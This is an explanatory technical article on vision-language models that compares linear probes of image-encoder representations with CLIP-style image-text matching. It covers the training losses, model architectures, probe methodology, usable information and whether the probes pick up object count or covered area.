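# Linear probes of visual representations compared with image-text matching in vision-language models

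## How vision-language models turn an image into an answer

A vision-language model (VLM) relates images to text, either by scoring how well a text fits an image or by generating text about it. Such a model can hold information that its answers do not show. Chandhok, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Response Wide Shut?*, found an example in CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. A linear probe, which is a single-layer classifier trained on the model's internal image vectors, gave the right count for 93.5% of synthetic pictures of one to four objects. CLIP's own answer, the caption with the highest match score, was right for 49% of the pictures, compared with 25% for guessing.

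The difference between the two figures, 44.5 points in this case, is the probe-response gap. Both figures come from the same image encoder, so CLIP's vectors contain the count in a form that a simple classifier can pick up, but the count often doesn't determine which caption scores highest. Part of the gap may come from the model and part from the two ways of measuring, since the probe gets labelled examples of the task and CLIP's matching gets none. Separating the two requires a fairly exact account of how a model gets from pixels to an answer, which differs between types of model.

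### Vectors, encoders and decoders

An embedding vector is a list of numbers, often around a thousand, that represents an input inside a neural network. The image encoder is the part of a VLM that turns pixels into such vectors. In most current models it is a vision transformer (ViT), which cuts the image into a grid of square patches, converts each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers that update each vector with information from the others.

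ViT-L/14, a common encoder size, uses patches 14 pixels wide, so an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 256 patch vectors. Many encoders add a summary vector (the "class token" in the literature), which belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. With it, ViT-L/14 outputs 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Other encoders build a summary at the end by combining the patch vectors into one (pooling). The visual latent is all of this output, before any text comes in.

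A text encoder likewise turns a sentence into a vector. CLIP's text encoder is a 12-layer transformer, and the vector at the end-of-text position represents the whole sentence. To compare an image with a sentence, CLIP scales their vectors to length 1 and takes the dot product, which gives their cosine similarity. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

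A language decoder, by contrast, generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far and any image vectors it receives. The response space, where a researcher reads the model's own answer, is therefore a set of similarity scores in some models and generated text in others.

### What the two main losses reward

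A loss is the quantity that training pushes down. CLIP's is contrastive. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, with $x_i$ the image vector and $y_i$ the text vector of pair $i$, both of length 1, the loss is

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right]$$

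The first fraction is the probability of picking the right text for image $i$ out of all the texts in the batch, and the second is the probability of picking the right image for text $i$. The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect these probabilities. The loss is lower when true pairs are more similar than mismatched ones. The caption does not have to be recoverable from the image vector, and encoding a detail such as the number of dogs lowers the loss only when it helps distinguish the true pair from the others in the batch. CLIP was trained with batches of 32,768 pairs, which makes about 1.07 billion wrong pairings per step, but few of these are likely to be mismatched only in the number of objects.

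SigLIP, a later model from Google DeepMind, changes the bookkeeping. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treated each of the $N^2$ pairings as its own yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{sig}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,x_i\cdot y_j+b)}}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatched one, and $t$ and $b$ are learned numbers. Like CLIP's loss, this one rewards high similarity for true pairs and low similarity for mismatched ones, but it scores each pair independently of the rest of the batch. It did better than CLIP's loss at batch sizes below about 16,000, and the advantage shrank as batches grew.

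The captioning loss asks for more. With $x$ now the image and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ the tokens of its caption,

$$L_{\text{cap}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}, x)$$

The captioning objective rewards a high probability for each token of the true caption, given the image and the tokens before it. Every word counts equally, including number words such as "three", but a word that is easy to guess from the earlier words has little effect on the image vectors. Radford and colleagues tried caption prediction first and abandoned it because it required too much compute. Their captioning transformer learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without their order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive objective made learning four times as efficient.

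### Contrastive and hybrid models

CLIP, a contrastive model, uses an image encoder to produce the visual latent. A linear projection then maps the summary vector into a shared space, where the text encoder also places the candidate captions. The answer is the caption with the highest cosine similarity to the image. SigLIP works the same way at test time. As *BiCLIP* (2026) describes, users typically convert SigLIP's scores into probabilities across the candidates, which doesn't change their order.

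A probe can use the patch vectors, the summary vector or the projected summary vector. Chandhok and colleagues trained the probe on the average of the encoder's output vectors for each image, whereas CLIP's similarity score uses the projected summary vector. The two measurements therefore may not use the same numbers, even though they start from the same encoder.

Hybrid models add a second loss. CoCa, built at Google (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), minimises a weighted sum of the contrastive and captioning losses. The lower half of its text decoder has no access to the image and produces a text vector for matching, while the upper half uses the image to predict the caption. Small attention layers condense the image encoder's output into one vector for matching and 256 vectors for captioning. Yu and colleagues chose this design after early experiments in which a single vector helped with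 recognition and a larger set helped with tasks that need detail from particular regions. CoCa can thus answer by similarity or by generating text. Chandhok and colleagues list it among models without a language decoder and use only its similarity scores, so their figures for CoCa don't cover the text it generates.

ALBEF, introduced in *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021), is another kind of hybrid, pre-trained without a captioning loss. It has an image encoder, a text encoder and, on top of both, a fusion encoder that combines the text with the image vectors layer by layer. The contrastive loss applies before fusion, to summary vectors that linear maps reduce to 256 numbers. After fusion, one loss trains the model to fill in masked words of the caption with the help of the image, and another trains a two-way classifier to judge whether text and image belong together.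 The classifier's training uses mismatched pairs that the contrastive score rates as similar, so it must rely on finer differences.

ALBEF therefore scores the match between an image and a text twice, with cosine similarity before fusion and with the classifier's probability after it. Chandhok and colleagues used the cosine similarity, so we cannot tell from a low score in their results whether the fusion encoder would have done better.

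### Encoder-decoder models

BLIP-2 and LLaVA pass the visual latent through a vision-language projection, a module that converts image vectors into inputs for a large language model. The language model then writes the answer.

BLIP-2's projection is designed to be a bottleneck. *BLIP-2* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts a small transformer called the Q-Former between a frozen image encoder and a frozen language model, whose weights do not change during training. The Q-Former has 32 learned query vectors that gather information from the encoder's output. With ViT-L/14 as the encoder, it reduces 257 vectors of 1,024 numbers to 32 vectors of 768, about 9% as many numbers.

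The first stage trains the Q-Former to extract visual information relevant to the paired text, using a contrastive loss, a text-generation loss and a match classifier like ALBEF's. In the second stage, a linear layer connects the 32 vectors to the language model, and training continues on text generation alone. The Q-Former is meant to pass on the useful visual information and drop the rest. If captions seldom mention a detail, the Q-Former could plausibly drop it, and a probe on the 32 vectors can test whether it did.

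LLaVA started with a much simpler projection. In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) multiplied each patch vector in $Z$, the output of CLIP's ViT-L/14, by one learned matrix, $H = WZ$, giving the language model Vicuna a separate input vector for each patch. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) describes the next version, LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and raised the image resolution to 336 pixels. That network maps 1,024 numbers per patch to 4,096, according to the set-up in *OnceSelect* (2026), so its output is large enough to preserve all the information it receives.

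LLaVA also adds instruction tuning, which is training on requests paired with good responses. Liu and colleagues first trained only $W$, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of conversations, detailed descriptions and reasoning about images. GPT-4 wrote these examples from captions and object positions, without access to the images. The loss is the same as for captioning, except that the context includes the user's question and the answer replaces the caption. BLIP-2 had no instruction tuning, so a wrong answer from it may come from misinterpreting the question, the image or both.

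LLaVA's CLIP image encoder stayed frozen throughout training, so a probe on LLaVA's visual latent is a probe on CLIP. However, LLaVA-1.5 takes its vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer, while CLIP's image-text matching uses the last layer.

| Model | Where a probe can attach | Where the answer is read |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, SigLIP (contrastive) | Patch vectors; summary vector; projected summary vector | Similarity scores |
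| CoCa (hybrid) | Encoder output; the single matching vector; the 256 captioning vectors | Similarity scores or generated text |
| ALBEF (hybrid) | Encoder output; 256-number projection; fusion encoder, where text is already mixed in | Similarity scores or the match classifier |
| BLIP-2 (encoder-decoder) | Encoder output; the 32 Q-Former vectors; vectors inside the decoder | Generated text |
| LLaVA (encoder-decoder, instruction-tuned) | Encoder output; projected patch vectors; vectors inside the decoder | Generated text |

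### Designs in current open models

Most open models still follow LLaVA's layout of encoder, projection and language model, and their encoders mostly come from contrastive training. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT as the most popular encoders. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) ranks combinations of encoder and language model, and the top nine all use versions of SigLIP 2. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) designed SigLIP 2 to improve on SigLIP both at image-text matching and at tasks that depend on individual patches, such as locating objects.

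An encoder trained with text still seems to have an advantage. The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) compares such an encoder with DINOv3, which learns from images alone, and reports that DINOv3 excelled at pure vision tasks but was slow to train as part of a VLM. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a scientific model at the trillion-parameter scale that also has a contrastively trained encoder, which was trained on about 300 million image-text pairs.

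Some models then train the encoder further, while others keep it frozen. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) draws on the contrast between Gemma 3, which keeps a SigLIP encoder frozen, and InternVL3, which trains its encoder jointly with the rest of the model. Qwen3-VL's encoder is also trained jointly. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), its developers began with SigLIP 2, trained it further on images of varying resolution, and later updated the encoder, projection and language model together on about a trillion tokens. The generation loss has also shaped the features that a probe on such an encoder measures, so results for the original SigLIP 2 may not carry over.

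Qwen3-VL also sends image information to the language model by more than one path. Besides the usual input, it takes vectors from three depths of the image encoder, projects each set separately and adds the results to the first three layers of the language model. This technique is a variant of DeepStack, and IBM's Granite models use another, according to *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026). A probe on the encoder's final layer therefore covers only part of the image information that the language model receives.

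Gemma 4 12B has no separate image encoder, so there is no obvious place for a linear probe. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the other sizes in its family have an encoder with 150 or 550 million parameters, but the 12B model cuts the image into patches of 48 by 48 pixels, applies one large matrix multiplication, adds position information, and sends the result into the language model.

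In *Virtual Encoders in Multimodal Transformers*, Ogata and Nakashima (2026) trained probes at every layer to tell 31 concepts apart in photographs. In Gemma 4 12B, probe accuracy was 8.4% at the language model's input and 95.5% at layer 21. In Qwen3-VL, which first processes the image with a dedicated encoder, accuracy was already 94.2% at the input. The early layers of Gemma 4 12B's language model therefore seem to do the encoder's job, and a researcher who probed only the input would wrongly conclude that the model held almost no information about the image.

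All of these measurements need the model's internal vectors. Anyone who downloads an open model can record them, but a company that sells access to a closed model normally returns only its output. Chandhok and colleagues left out GPT-4V and Gemini for this reason. Outsiders can still measure how often a closed model counts objects correctly, but when it miscounts, only the company that built it could use a probe to find out whether the correct count was in its image vectors.

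## What a linear probe of the visual representation measures

A linear probe measures how accurately weighted sums of the numbers in an image vector predict a label, such as the number of objects in the picture. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) brought the method to computer vision by training a separate linear classifier on the output of each layer of an image-recognition network. They compared the probes to thermometers because probes take readings in many places without influencing the network. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) credit two groups in language research with independently introducing the same technique in 2016.

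### Fitting and scoring a probe

The researcher runs a set of labelled images through the frozen image encoder and stores one vector $z$ for each. If there are $K$ possible labels and $z$ has $d$ numbers, the probe consists of a table $W$ of $K \times d$ weights and a list $b$ of $K$ offsets. Each label's score is its entry in $Wz + b$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

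$$p(k \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_k\cdot z + b_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{w_j\cdot z + b_j}}$$

Here $w_k$ is the row of $W$ for label $k$. Logistic regression chooses $W$ and $b$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(y_i \mid z_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives a high probability to the true label $y_i$ of each of the $n$ training images. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, unlike training a deep network, so it cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

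The trained probe predicts the label with the highest score, $\arg\max(Wz + b)$. Its accuracy is the share of correct predictions on images not used in training. Accuracy on the training images would be of little use, because a linear classifier with 1,024 inputs can fit almost any labels for 1,000 images, including random ones.

Suppose that $z$ has only two numbers, that the possible counts are one, two and three, and that training ended with

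$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 2 & 0\\ 3 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix}0\\ -1.5\\ -4\end{pmatrix}$$

The three scores are then $z_1$, $2z_1 - 1.5$ and $3z_1 - 4$. The second number in $z$ has no effect. The prediction switches from one to two when $z_1$ passes 1.5, and from two to three when it passes 2.5. With four held-out images, the results might look like this:

| Vector $z$ | True count | Scores for one, two, three | Prediction |
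|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 0.4) | one | 1.2, 0.9, −0.4 | one |
| (2.2, 0.7) | two | 2.2, 2.9, 2.6 | two |
| (2.6, 0.1) | two | 2.6, 3.7, 3.8 | three |
| (3.1, 0.9) | three | 3.1, 4.7, 5.3 | three |

Three of the four predictions are correct, so the accuracy is 75%. The probe classifies the image in the second row correctly but with low confidence, since the softmax gives probabilities of 22%, 45% and 33%.

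Real probes are larger. Chandhok and colleagues used 21,600 training images and 2,160 test images for counting. A probe that chooses among four possible counts, using the 1,024 numbers that CLIP's ViT-L/14 produces per patch, has 4,100 parameters.

### What a high score supports

Researchers use high probe scores to support three different claims about a label such as the count: that the vectors contain information about it, that weighted sums are enough to extract this information (linear accessibility), and that the model uses this information when it answers.

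A high score on held-out images is good evidence that the vectors contain information about the count. If the vectors had no statistical connection to the count, a classifier could do better than guessing on new images only by luck. A high score is also good evidence that this information is linearly accessible, because the probe computes only weighted sums.

A linear probe can find information that the model does not use. The researcher adds the probe's weights $W$ and bias $b$ from outside, and the model may contain nothing that computes a similar sum. In Alain and Bengio's experiment with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, a probe on the raw pixels had a test error of 8%, and probes on the untrained network's random features brought this down to 2%. The untrained network could not classify digits itself, so it was not using the information that the probes found. To show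 that a model uses the information, researchers have to change the vectors and see whether the model's answer changes.

### Why a low score does not show absence

A picture shows two objects side by side, one red and one blue, and one of them is a cube and the other a sphere. Let $z_1$ be 1 if the left object is red and −1 if it is blue, and let $z_2$ be 1 if the left object is a cube and −1 if it is a sphere. These two numbers determine the scene. The cube is red when $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal, and blue when they differ.

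A linear probe cannot learn this rule. With two labels, only the difference between their scores matters, so the probe amounts to checking whether $w_1z_1 + w_2z_2 + b$ is positive. To answer "red cube" for the layouts (1, 1) and (−1, −1), it needs

$$w_1 + w_2 + b > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 - w_2 + b > 0$$

and adding these gives $b > 0$. To answer "blue cube" for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), it needs

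$$w_1 - w_2 + b < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad -w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$$

which gives $b < 0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four conditions. If the encoder also supplied the product $z_1z_2$, the task would be trivial, although the product adds no information that was not already in $z_1$ and $z_2$.

Probes also seem to miss information in real models. Chandhok and colleagues tested whether models could tell if one object was left of, right of, above or below another. A probe on the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 13B was correct for 50.5% of the pictures, but the model's own answer was correct for 74%. LLaVA gets all its information about the picture from that encoder, and a language model without the picture scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the encoder's output must have contained more about position than the probe extracted.

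### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the distinction between present and accessible information. In one of its examples, an encrypted message carries as much Shannon information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. But the encrypted message is almost useless to anyone with limited computation.

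Their measure depends on a set $\mathcal{V}$ of allowed predictors, each of which turns an input into probabilities for the label. The set must include predictors that ignore the input. The remaining uncertainty about a label $Y$, given a vector $Z$, is the lowest average loss that any allowed predictor $f$ can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[z](y)\right]$$

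The usable information, or $\mathcal{V}$-information, is the reduction in loss that comes from seeing the vector:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid Z)$$

where $\varnothing$ stands for no input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, this is Shannon's mutual information. If it contains only linear predictors, it is the information that a linear probe can extract. As *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out, a representation can then have high total information about a label and little usable information.

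The cube and the sphere are an extreme case. If the four layouts are equally common, the colour of the cube carries one bit of information, and an unrestricted predictor can recover all of it from $z_1$ and $z_2$. A linear predictor can do no better than giving each colour a probability of one half every time, so the linearly usable information is zero. Adding the product $z_1z_2$ as an input raises the linearly usable information to one bit.

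Computation can create usable information even though it can never increase Shannon information, so a deeper layer can give a better probe score than the pixels it came from. In ResNet-50, a network trained to recognise 1,000 classes, Alain and Bengio found a probe error of 99% at the pixels and 31% near the output. They give the example of a photo of a lion, which is far more useful to a person in danger than the raw computer code of the same image file.

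Estimates of usable information from a trained probe tend to be too low. The probe's expected loss on new images cannot be lower than the best that $\mathcal{V}$ allows, and it will be higher if the probe had too little data or a badly chosen penalty. Accuracy is a cruder measure because it depends only on which label the probe ranks first, not on how confident the probe is.

### Settings that change the score

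The choice of layer can matter as much as the choice of model. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) reports results for probes of small object counts in street scenes. In the model Ovis2.5, for objects 10 metres away, accuracy corrected for guessing rose from 67.6% at layer 12 to 87.8% at layer 16, in the middle of the language model. Accuracy at the image encoder was lower for distant objects. A researcher who tries many layers and reports the best one needs to choose it on separate images, or the reported score will be too high.

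Layers also differ in size. Some layers of Inception v3, another image classifier, output hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, so Alain and Bengio kept a random 1,000 from each layer. They acknowledge that this favoured layers with fewer outputs.

Pooling can hide information completely. If a change in the picture affects $M$ of the $N$ patch vectors, the average of all $N$ moves only about $M/N$ as far as the affected vectors do. For a small object on 4 of 256 patches, the average moves about 1/64 as far, and every other object in the picture also affects it.

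Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan (2026), in *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models*, measured the effect with a frozen SigLIP encoder. Each picture contained one small target among 10 to 50 other objects, and the classifier had to name the target's colour and shape. It scored a success only if it was right for both the original picture and a version with a different target, so guessing would succeed 2.8% of the time. The classifier succeeded at most 3.5% of the time when it used either the plain average of the patch vectors or SigLIP's own summary vector. It reached 93.5% with a weighted average trained to pick out the relevant patches, and 99.3% with an average of only the patches at the target's known location.

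The patch vectors therefore already contained the information. The classifier in this experiment failed on the pooled vectors even though it had a hidden layer, which made it somewhat more flexible than a linear probe. The weighted average is not a linear readout either, because its weights depend on the image. In the terms of Xu and colleagues, it belongs to a larger set $\mathcal{V}$, so its success is evidence that the information is present but not that a linear probe could extract it.

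The amount of labelled data and the penalty $\lambda$ together affect the probe's held-out accuracy. With few images or a very small penalty, the probe fits chance patterns in the training set, which lowers its held-out accuracy. With a very large penalty, the weights shrink towards zero and the probe predicts the most common label. *NumerosityVLM* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used one fixed setting for the linear probes in its study of counting, and tried five settings on one model to check that the choice made no important difference.

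The number of classes sets the score that guessing would reach. Fu and colleagues had twelve counts between 1 and 100, so guessing gives 8.3%, compared with 25% for four counts. A common correction rescales an accuracy $a$ to

$$\frac{a - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

so that 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. The 93.5% for CLIP becomes 91.3%. The correction takes no account of how similar the classes are, and telling three objects from four is a different task from telling 74 from 100.

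The ranking of encoders depends on the task. *Localization vs. Semantics* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared CLIP with MAE, which learned from images alone by filling in hidden patches. With a linear classifier on top, CLIP scored higher at naming objects (51.5% against 49.5%). MAE was better at tracing the outlines of objects, a task that required a more complex classifier. Li and colleagues also found that scores were sensitive to image size and patch size, and kept both as similar as they could across models. A probe score depends on the task and the classifier as well as the encoder, so the scores of two encoders are comparable only if the rest of the set-up is the same.

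### Checks on a high score

A probe might do well because it is good at learning the task, regardless of the vectors it is given. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to detect this. They trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the internal vectors of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so that "cat", for example, might count as a verb wherever it appeared. These labels follow no rule of grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

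A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The more flexible probe was no better on the real task in any meaningful way, and it did nearly as well when the labels were meaningless. This is a strong argument for keeping probes linear, although the linear probe's score on the control task shows that it can memorise a good deal too. Smaller hidden layers and, in this task, fewer training examples also increased selectivity.

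Studies of images usually shuffle the labels from image to image, which is a much weaker test. The same words recur in training and test sentences, but test images are normally new, so memorising random labels for the training images does not help. Any probe, however flexible, should therefore score near the level of guessing, as happened in the counting control of Chandhok and colleagues. Shuffling can still reveal mistakes, such as scoring a probe on its own training images, and it shows the true guessing level when some labels are more common than others. A closer counterpart to Hewitt and Liang's control would assign a random count to each kind of object, so that every picture of dogs is labelled "three" and every picture of cars "one".

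*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the original control task, which assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success. ELMo's vectors carry the identity of each word, and the random labels depend on nothing else, so accuracy on the control task partly reflects the vectors. The paper introduces a probing method that scored 74.5% on random parts of speech, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. By selectivity it looked like the worst of the methods compared, although other tests suggested it was the best.

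For image probes, a correlated cue is probably the more serious problem. Shuffling the labels breaks every connection between image and label, including those that run through some other property of the image. A probe that relied entirely on such a property would do well on the real labels and fail on the shuffled ones, so it would have high selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, takes high selectivity to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but that conclusion requires other evidence that rules out the alternatives.

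A control can test whether a probe relies on a particular cue. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict which internal states of a language model lead to a correct answer when researchers copy them into another run. Earlier states in the chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the connection between position and success. All 50 probes at the main layers did better than this control, so they must have used information other than position. A similar control for counting would shuffle the counts only among pictures in which the objects cover the same area. A probe that relied on area alone would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

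Another check is to probe an untrained encoder with the same design and random weights. If its score is just as high, the trained encoder's score is no evidence that training produced the information. Untrained encoders can score well, as the handwritten digits showed. But similar scores can also make training seem to have added less than it did. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 96.3% on an untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer, but selectivity was 20.6 points for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo. The probe on the untrained network therefore probably relied more on recognising individual words.

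Researchers can also hold out combinations of attributes, for example by training a probe for shape on red cubes and blue spheres and testing it on blue cubes and red spheres. A probe that succeeds has not merely learned to tell colours apart, but it may still rely on a cue that accompanies shape in every combination, such as the number of corners.

A probe for number can be tested on counts outside its training range. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a linear probe that was trained on pictures of up to 49 objects and stayed accurate on pictures of up to 120, so it cannot have memorised what each count looks like. However, if the objects are all about the same size, the area they cover grows with their number, and a probe that relied on area would also pass this test.

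### Number or covered area?

Counting is a hard case for probes because many properties of a picture change with the number of objects. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) discusses one such property, clutter. Probes on an image encoder predicted well when a model would miscount, but probably because pictures with many objects are cluttered and models make more errors on them.

A probe is especially likely to rely on covered area when it uses averaged patch vectors. Suppose an encoder does not represent number, but one of the 1,024 values in each patch vector is 1 for a patch on an object and 0 for a patch of background. If each object covers 8 of 256 patches, the average of this value is 0.031 for one object, 0.063 for two, 0.094 for three and 0.125 for four. A linear probe can turn these averages into perfect counts, just as the example probe turned $z_1$ into one, two or three.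 Chandhok and colleagues used such averages, and their control task only shuffled the labels, so CLIP's 93.5% could come from number, area or both.

Fu and colleagues built a set of images that could separate object count from total object area. In their baseline images, every object has an area of 2,500 pixels, so the total area rises with the count. In another condition, the total area stays at 250,000 pixels and the objects shrink as their number grows. That total equals the area of 100 baseline objects, so a probe that had learned only area from the baseline images would predict 100 for every image in the other condition.

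But they trained their probes on pictures of dots with the same sizes and positions as the baseline objects, where the covered area exactly determines the count. They found that the count becomes linearly readable early in the image encoder, where one might also expect a simple property like covered area to appear. Training on the condition with constant total area would not solve the problem by itself, since the size of each object then determines the count. The convincing result would be a single probe that works in both conditions with the same weights.

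*RepProbe* (2026) shows how to run such tests in its study of whether probes can count repeated actions in video. Longer clips tend to contain more repetitions, so the paper compares the probe with a predictor given only the clip's length. For Cosmos-Reason2, the length-only predictor had an error of 0.57, compared with 0.30 for the probe. After the effect of length was statistically removed, the probe's predictions still correlated with the true count at 0.71. The probe also worked on synthetic clips that all lasted four seconds.

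Some older evidence suggests that a network can represent number and area separately. *Subitizing with Variational Autoencoders* (2018) describes a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, in which one or two internal values responded to number or to total area. That network was much smaller and simpler than CLIP, so the result shows only that such a separation is possible.

Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, examined 46 image encoders using four kinds of picture: dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and rendered spheres. Within each kind, they paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three and calculated the average difference between their vectors. They then checked whether the direction of this difference matched the differences in the other kinds of picture.

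Every encoder represented the change from two to three as a consistent direction within a single kind of picture, but the directions for different kinds of picture matched better than chance in only 46.9% of tests. An encoder trained on ordinary class labels failed 8 of 12 comparisons, while a CLIP model passed all 12. A probe can therefore count dots accurately even when the encoder represents "three" quite differently in pictures of fingers.

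Sonthalia and colleagues found a match in CLIP between dots and digits. Covered area probably does not explain it, because a handwritten 3 is one object and covers about as much of the picture as a handwritten 2. This suggests that CLIP represents something more abstract, perhaps because captions use the same word for three dots and the digit 3. The experiment does not directly test whether probes rely on area, since it does not vary area independently of number.

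The match between directions was weak, though. CLIP's values between different kinds of picture ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, where 1 means an identical direction. The highest was from dots to spheres, both of which show separate round objects that cover more of the picture as their number grows. In a SigLIP model, the values between dots and spheres were 0.54 and 0.49, and no other pair exceeded 0.39. In MAE, dots and spheres were the only pair that matched at all. The area covered and the resemblance between dots and spheres could each explain part of this pattern.

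## What image-text similarity matching measures

Image-text similarity matching is how a contrastive model such as CLIP produces an answer without a separately trained probe. Its accuracy depends on the image encoder, the text encoder, and how the researcher words the candidate texts.

### The matching rule

The researcher writes each possible answer $c$ as a sentence $t(c)$, usually by putting a class name into a template such as "a photo of a {name}". With $e_{\text{image}}$ and $e_{\text{text}}$ as the two encoders, the prediction for a picture $x$ is

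$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\big(e_{\text{image}}(x),\, e_{\text{text}}(t(c))\big)$$

The matching rule has no parameters to fit, so it needs no labelled images from the task. Each score depends only on the image and one sentence, so adding a candidate sentence does not change the other scores. Accuracy still depends on the list of candidates, since a husky is easier to recognise when "wolf" is not an option.

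A common variant uses a set $T$ of templates and averages the resulting text vectors for each class:

$$\hat{c}(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos\Big(e_{\text{image}}(x),\ \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T} e_{\text{text}}(t(c))\Big)$$

Radford and colleagues used 80 templates for ImageNet, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". They averaged the vectors rather than the predictions, so each class has only one vector and classifying an image takes no longer than with a single template. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces a new model for images, video and text, still calls this procedure standard and uses the same 80 templates.

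### Text vectors as classifier weights

Matching is a linear classifier with the same form as a linear probe, except that it has no offsets $b$ and its weight vectors all have the same length. If $z$ is the image vector and $w_c$ the text vector for answer $c$, both scaled to length 1, the cosine similarities are $Wz$, where $W$ is the matrix with one text vector per row. *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) writes CLIP's classifier in this form, with the temperature $\tau$ included in the weights. The important difference is that logistic regression fits a probe's weights to labelled images, while the text encoder computes each weight vector for matching from a sentence, without using any images from the task. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) treats prompts as linear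 probes, and its theory covers weights obtained either way.

CLIP's training in effect optimizes it to produce classifier weights from text. Radford and colleagues point out that each training batch amounts to an artificial classification task in which every class has one image and a text description.

This form also shows which part of the image vector matters. With two candidates, matching prefers the first when

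$$(w_1 - w_2)\cdot z > 0$$

so the only thing that counts is how far $z$ points along the difference between the two text vectors. Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, gives the general version. Any image vector is the sum of a part inside the span of the text vectors (everything that weighted sums of them can reach) and a part at right angles to it. The second part has a dot product of zero with every text vector, so it cannot affect the answer. Four captions for one to four objects span at most four dimensions, out of several hundred in CLIP's shared space.

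### An example with one and two cats

Suppose an image encoder gives every picture of one cat the vector (0.98, −0.20, 0.05) and every picture of two cats the vector (0.98, 0.20, 0.05). The count is in the second number. The text encoder gives "one cat" the vector (0.98, 0, 0.20) and "two cats" the vector (0.98, 0, −0.20), which differ only in the third number.

For the picture of one cat, the dot product with "one cat" is

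$$0.98^2 + (-0.20)\cdot 0 + 0.05\cdot 0.20 = 0.9704$$

and with "two cats" it is $0.98^2 - 0.05\cdot 0.20 = 0.9504$. The picture of two cats gives exactly the same values, because the captions multiply its second number by zero. All four vectors are very slightly longer than 1, and dividing by the lengths gives the cosine similarities:

| Picture | Similarity to "one cat" | Similarity to "two cats" | Matching | Probe |
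|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cat | 0.969 | 0.949 | one | one |
| Two cats | 0.969 | 0.949 | one | two |

The probe predicts "two" when the second number is positive, and it is always right. If there are equally many pictures of each kind, matching is right half the time, the same as guessing, so the probe-response gap is 50 percentage points.

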